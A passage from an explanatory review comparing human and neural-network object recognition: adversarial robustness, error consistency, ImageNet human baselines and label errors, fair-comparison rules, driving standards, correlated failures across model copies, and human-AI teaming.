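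Networks changed their answers after much smaller image changes than people did. Yuan and colleagues put the difference at more than 100 times, but they measured change by its mean square, which grows with the square of the distance between two images. In ℓ2 distance, people needed changes about 19 times as large as networks did to mistake a human face for a monkey's, and about 11 times as large to mistake a monkey's face for a human's. The true difference may be smaller, because it is easier to compute the best perturbation for a network than for a person.

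When the starting image was noise, the result was reversed. People reported a face after a very small change, while the networks needed a change larger than replacing the noise with a real face. This fits people's tendency to see faces in plug sockets. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because people only had to say whether there was a face, while the network had to choose "human face" over about 1,000 other answers.

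### Comparing decisions read from brains and networks

A system can resist small changes to an image as well as IT does and still classify ordinary images differently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compared monkeys' brains with networks on whole categories of object. It used recordings from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects such as cars, chairs and fruit.

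For each pair of categories, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two. This placed every image on a line from, for example, "clearly a car" to "clearly a chair", with uncertain images near the middle. They did the same with each network and correlated the two sets of positions, correcting for noise. Two systems score highly if the same cars fall closest to the chair end in both, even if both systems classify every car correctly.

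| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ordinary ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones resembled the monkeys less. This agrees with Linsley's results, but not with the 2021 finding that more training data often brought networks' errors closer to people's. Part of the explanation may be that differences in accuracy limit κ, as Qian and colleagues also point out.

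Qian and colleagues also question how earlier studies turned a network's 1,000 categories into 16. Averaging the probabilities for related categories made networks favour some answers, and networks that favoured the same answers made the same mistakes. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's output, the networks no longer agreed exceptionally well. Some of the agreement between early networks, such as the κ of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, may therefore come from the averaging.

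The new measure has its own weaknesses. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, without choosing an answer. Their "decisions" are the best that a simple classifier could extract from 100 neurons, and the animals might have chosen differently. The 0.57 is only a rough guide to how alike monkeys are, because it comes from two animals. In the 2018 experiment, the macaques actually made choices, and they too agreed with people about hard images more than the networks did.

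## Whether human performance is a sufficient benchmark

*Can you hear me now?* (2020) notes that researchers often call a vision system "human-level" when it matches people's average accuracy on a test. The term can also mean that the system's errors resemble people's, or that it does as well as people on the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

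### One system, three standards

Average accuracy and error consistency (κ) cover the first two meanings. For inputs chosen to do harm, researchers use worst-case accuracy:

worst-case accuracy = share of images an observer still gets right after the most harmful change allowed

In an invented example, a driver and a network each read the same 1,000 road signs, and each gets 950 right. They have 3 missed signs in common, which is close to the average of 2.5 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

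κ = (0.906 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.01

Each sign then gets the small sticker most likely to mislead the network. The network now reads 20 signs correctly, and the driver reads 940. The network meets the human standard for average accuracy, but it makes very different errors from the driver and fails badly under attack.

The stickers were designed to mislead the network, so the driver had an easier test. Nobody knows how to calculate the sticker most likely to mislead a person, and a more misleading one might lower the driver's score well below 940. Any measured human score is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case human accuracy.

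The relevant standard depends on the task. Average accuracy may be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a passport gate must also detect impostors who choose disguises to get past it.

### How ImageNet got its human score

The best-known human baseline in the field comes mainly from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a web page, built by the organisers of the annual ImageNet contest, that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures of each. The annotator chose five categories, and the answer counted as right if the official label was among them. The contest scored networks the same way.

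One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8% of the same 1,500 images wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. The network was therefore either slightly worse or much better than a person, depending on which annotator is used as the benchmark.

Many of the first annotator's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. About 37% came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24% happened because the annotator did not think of the right category. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved very small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand. None of the annotator's mistakes were of this kind.

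The published counts give a κ for agreement in errors of about 0.30 between the first annotator and GoogLeNet, and about 0.23 between the two annotators on the 204 images that both labelled. This difference does not establish that the first annotator's errors were more like the network's than like the second annotator's, because the two annotators shared only five missed images, and the organisers thought that two of those had the wrong label.

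In early 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and described it as surpassing human-level performance. The human figure was the first annotator's error rate of 5.1%.

### What relabelling changed

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues checked ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's makers had searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked people whether each picture contained it. Someone asked only about a quill might say yes to a picture of a feather boa. Beyer and colleagues instead showed people up to eight possible labels at once, mostly suggested by networks, and let them accept several. When a recent network disagreed with the old label and people accepted only one of the two answers, they more often accepted the network's.

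But networks had also learned the quirks of the original ImageNet labels. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk too, all of which are ImageNet categories. An observer who picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, while two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. A person who had never studied the labels could not do this, so part of the networks' lead came from predicting which of the correct labels was the official one.

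In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues accepted any correct label and trained people much more thoroughly. Five of the researchers practised for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. They then labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer collection made in nearly the same way.

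| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five people | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Least accurate of the five | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

The gap between the best person and the best network was small enough to be due to chance on the original photographs, but not on the new ones. All five people scored within a percentage point of their earlier result, while the networks dropped by 5 to 8 points.

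Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large network made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. They decided that 44% were not clearly mistakes, because the answer was right or debatable, or the official label was faulty. In the example that gave the paper its title, the network called unbaked, ring-shaped dough a bagel.

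With the corrected labels, the best network scored 98.6% on Shankar's 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the best person scored 97.4%. The person still led on inanimate objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. Correcting the labels raised the person's score by only 0.1 points, probably because Shankar's group had already reviewed the human answers.

Vasudevan and colleagues considered about 40% of the remaining mistakes, and 36% of those made by the highest-scoring network, obvious to anyone who knew the categories. One example was calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. These networks were more accurate on average than the best person but still made mistakes that hardly any person would.

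So many ImageNet labels are in doubt that a model's lead of one or two points over people may come from the labels rather than from better recognition. Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen. The contest's organisers found about 0.3% in their 2014 sample, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) put the figure at 6% or more. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Their estimate differs from the earlier ones partly because they also redefined many categories.

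Newer tests have the same problem. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different models agreed, and measured how often the official label differed from their shared answer. This happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often in six tests derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet with the corrected labels. The audit by Kang and colleagues showed that many newer tests also lack a usable human score.

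### Choosing a name and thinking of one

In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), researchers at the University of Plymouth avoided disputed labels by using only photographs that eight volunteers had all named correctly. The photographs came from ObjectNet and showed nine kinds of object, including plates, helmets and bananas. The researchers varied the kind of answer they asked for. In one experiment, 398 people chose among the nine names. In another, two groups of 25 typed any word they liked. The best network, CoCa, which learned from images and text, chose from the same nine categories in the first experiment and from all 1,000 ImageNet labels in the second.

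| Observer | Nine names to choose from | No short list |
|---|---|---|
| People, 50 ms view | 86% | 71% |
| People, no time limit | not tested | 94% |
| CoCa | 92% | 70% |

CoCa did better than people who had only a glimpse of the image when there were nine names to choose from. Without the list, it did about as well as those people and far worse than people with time to look. Whether CoCa is "human-level" therefore depends on how long people looked and whether they had a list.

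The experiment favoured people by including only photographs that people could name. But people could answer with any word, while the network only had to choose from 1,000 labels. CoCa dates from 2022, and current models would probably do better.

The Plymouth researchers also report that CoCa agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another, with κ values of about 0.8. This κ compares the names observers chose, not whether they were right or wrong on the same images, so any two accurate observers will score highly. Suppose a person is right 86% of the time and CoCa 92%, their mistakes are unrelated, and all nine names are equally common. They would agree on about 79% of the photographs, compared with 11% if both answered at random, which gives a κ of about 0.77.

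κ = (0.793 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111) = 0.77

Nearly all of the reported agreement could come from photographs that people and networks both identified correctly. The researchers point out that when people and networks misidentified the same photograph, they often gave different wrong answers.

### Rules for a fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what someone knows or can do in principle, and performance is what they actually do on a given occasion. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be only because they can't control their hands well.

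Some differences remain after a fairer test. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee with people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never learned its grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference than his inability to speak.

Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people with machines:

- Give the machine human limits. Wolff and colleagues did this when they blurred CLIP's images.
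- Give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels.
- Where the same task would be unfair to one side, give each a version that suits it, as with the chimpanzee's signs.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to try to isolate the one difference they care about and to make the conditions as similar as possible. It also warns them not to assume that a method that works is the only one that could, that a result from one set of images holds for others, or that a machine that succeeds must have done so the way a person would.

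Their own experiment shows that this assumption can mislead. They made line drawings in which one outline was either closed or open. People classified 88% of the drawings correctly, and a retrained ResNet-50 classified 99.95% correctly. But when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network did little better than chance, which suggests it hadn't learned what a closed shape is.

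A BagNet trained on the same task reached almost 90% accuracy, although it processes only small patches and so could not have followed an outline around the picture. It relied on loose ends of short lines, which appeared only in pictures with an open shape. ResNet-50 evidently used some other clue, because it still did well on pictures where this clue no longer worked.

In another case, a difference between people and networks disappeared when the test conditions were matched. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had reported in 2016 that people suddenly stop recognising a minimal image when it shrinks slightly, while networks decline gradually. But they had found those images by testing people. When Funke and colleagues searched for a network's own minimal images, its recognition dropped about as suddenly as people's had.

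Such rules can prevent comparisons from holding machines to an unfairly high standard or people to an unfairly low one. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing people too avoids this problem, and Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose a procedure for doing so in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*.

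Fair conditions are not always the most useful ones, though. Firestone's rules help scientists find out whether two systems work alike, but a hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program should let the radiologist zoom in and take as long as usual, even if the program can do neither.

### Reasons to use people as the standard

Human accuracy shows that a score is achievable, but it isn't an upper limit. Shankar and colleagues argue that because people did equally well on old and new photographs, a system that can handle both must be achievable. This is a good reason to keep improving a network that does worse than people, but not a reason to stop once it matches them. On some of the LAION-C distortions, the best network was far more accurate than the best person.

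People's errors are also familiar. Drivers slow down near a parked van because they know that people may not see a child behind it, and engineers put signs where a hurried driver will notice them. These precautions would also suit a machine with humanlike errors. This is a reason for machines to match people's errors, but a high average score doesn't show that they do. Familiarity also makes people tolerate errors they might prevent. Passport officers, for example, had been accepting mismatched faces for years before researchers measured how often.

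Some laws already use human drivers as the benchmark for automated cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires them to avoid crashes that a skilled and attentive driver could avoid. Its guidance includes a model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger when another car cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time.

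These laws require better driving than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. But they cover driving as a whole rather than vision. A car that misreads signs could meet the requirement by compensating with radar and a map, and a car that reads every sign correctly could still fail by braking too late. The laws therefore give little support to the idea that a system is safe if it matches people on a test of photographs.

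### Reasons to want a different standard

One objection is that people make many mistakes when they hurry, so a machine that merely matches them may not be good enough. This is an objection to careless baselines, which researchers can avoid by testing people who have plenty of time, as Kang and colleagues recommend. The hurried score is still useful when the machine would replace a hurried person. A car that reads signs as well as a driver does at a glance would be no worse than that driver, though it ought to do better because its cameras record continuously.

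Recordings by Guo and colleagues suggest that primate vision may also have weak points, so it may not be the ideal of robustness. But nobody has shown that the tiny changes they used make people misidentify anything. People remain the better model to copy for resistance to attack until someone finds a way to fool them as easily as machines can be fooled.

A third complaint is that developers can no longer learn anything from the human standard, because models already outscore people on many tests. Models do have higher average accuracy on those tests, but they still have things to learn from people, as the dough and the jigsaw puzzle show. Where models are clearly better even under fair conditions, as with matching good photographs of strangers, developers should compare a new system with the best existing one. Beating a passport officer, for example, is far too low a standard for approving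 a face recognition system today.

### The same error in every copy

Identical copies of a network can all fail at once, even if their average error rate is the same as that of people, who differ from one another. Suppose that 1,000 drivers pass a confusing sign and each has a 5% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. About 50 will misread it, and the number will nearly always be between 36 and 64. Now suppose that 1,000 cars run the same network, which misreads 5% of such signs, and that all the cars receive the same image of the sign. There is a 5% chance that all 1,000 cars misread it and a 95% chance that none do.

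In Phoenix in December 2023, a self-driving Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The cars had detected the pickup, so recognition had not failed, but cars running the same software could repeat a recognition error in the same way.

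Copies of a model also have an advantage, because one correction can reach all of them. Waymo updated its whole fleet within about a month, but nobody can update every driver who misreads a badly placed signal. Eight earlier drivers had also passed the red signal near Paddington, so people's errors aren't fully independent either. Real cars approach a sign from different angles and in different light, so they would rarely all fail together.

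Networks with different designs often make the same mistakes, so buying them from several companies would do less to prevent simultaneous failures than one might expect. A regulator who knows only a system's average accuracy can't tell how many copies would fail together. Finding out requires testing how the errors of different copies and different networks overlap.

### When different errors are useful

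If a person and a network miss different images, each can correct some of the other's mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tiny photographs from ten categories, such as frogs and ships. Individual people had labelled about 82% of them correctly. Thirteen networks, trained on labels from the same people, scored between 84.5% and 90.0%.

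The researchers first calculated how well a perfect referee would do, one who picks the right answer whenever at least one partner has given it. The table shows two partnerships with the same network, which scored 85.0% on its own. The κ values are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Partner | Partner's own accuracy | With a perfect referee | κ between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 95.8% | 0.1 |
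| Another network | 90.0% | 92.3% | 0.56 |

The person was the less accurate partner but the more useful one, because the two networks missed so many of the same images.

No such referee exists, so Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule. They used the network's answer unless its confidence fell below a threshold, in which case they used the person's. This raised the accuracy of the 13 networks by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Adding the best available second network instead raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

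Some of the benefit may have come from correcting careless mistakes. Workers paid to label thousands of tiny pictures make such mistakes, and a network is unlikely to make the same ones. When the researchers took the majority answer of three people, accuracy rose to 91.0%, higher than any network's. But combining that majority answer with a network's could raise accuracy further, to about 93%, so the network also corrected mistakes that the three people had in common.

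The rule worked partly because the person answered without seeing the network's choice. People who see a machine's answer before choosing their own may use it badly, as in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. But seeing the machine's answer can help when people have time to check it. In an earlier trial that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time they adopted its answer or added it to their own, and otherwise they decided it was wrong.

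### When nobody expects the error

The same difference becomes dangerous when people use their own sense of difficulty to decide which images to check. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 images, and a supervisor has time to review only the 1,000 that look hardest. If the network struggles with the same images as people, perhaps 80 of its mistakes will be among those 1,000. If its mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, only about 10 will be, and the other 90 will go unreviewed.

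A safety driver, who watches a car's software and can step in if it fails, faces a similar problem. The driver will probably pay attention in fog or at a crowded junction, but may relax on an empty road in sunshine. If the software fails there, the driver is less likely to step in than in fog. Other road users can't prepare for such a failure either. People may also trust the software too much, as they did when they overestimated how well an AI system would read altered road signs.

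Supervisors can do better by checking the images on which the network has low confidence, as Liu and colleagues did, because a network's confidence predicts its own mistakes much better than it predicts people's. But this method misses mistakes made with high confidence. The networks that labeled red hatching a baseball or an orange curve a volcano did so with near certainty, so a rule based on confidence would never have sent those images to a person.
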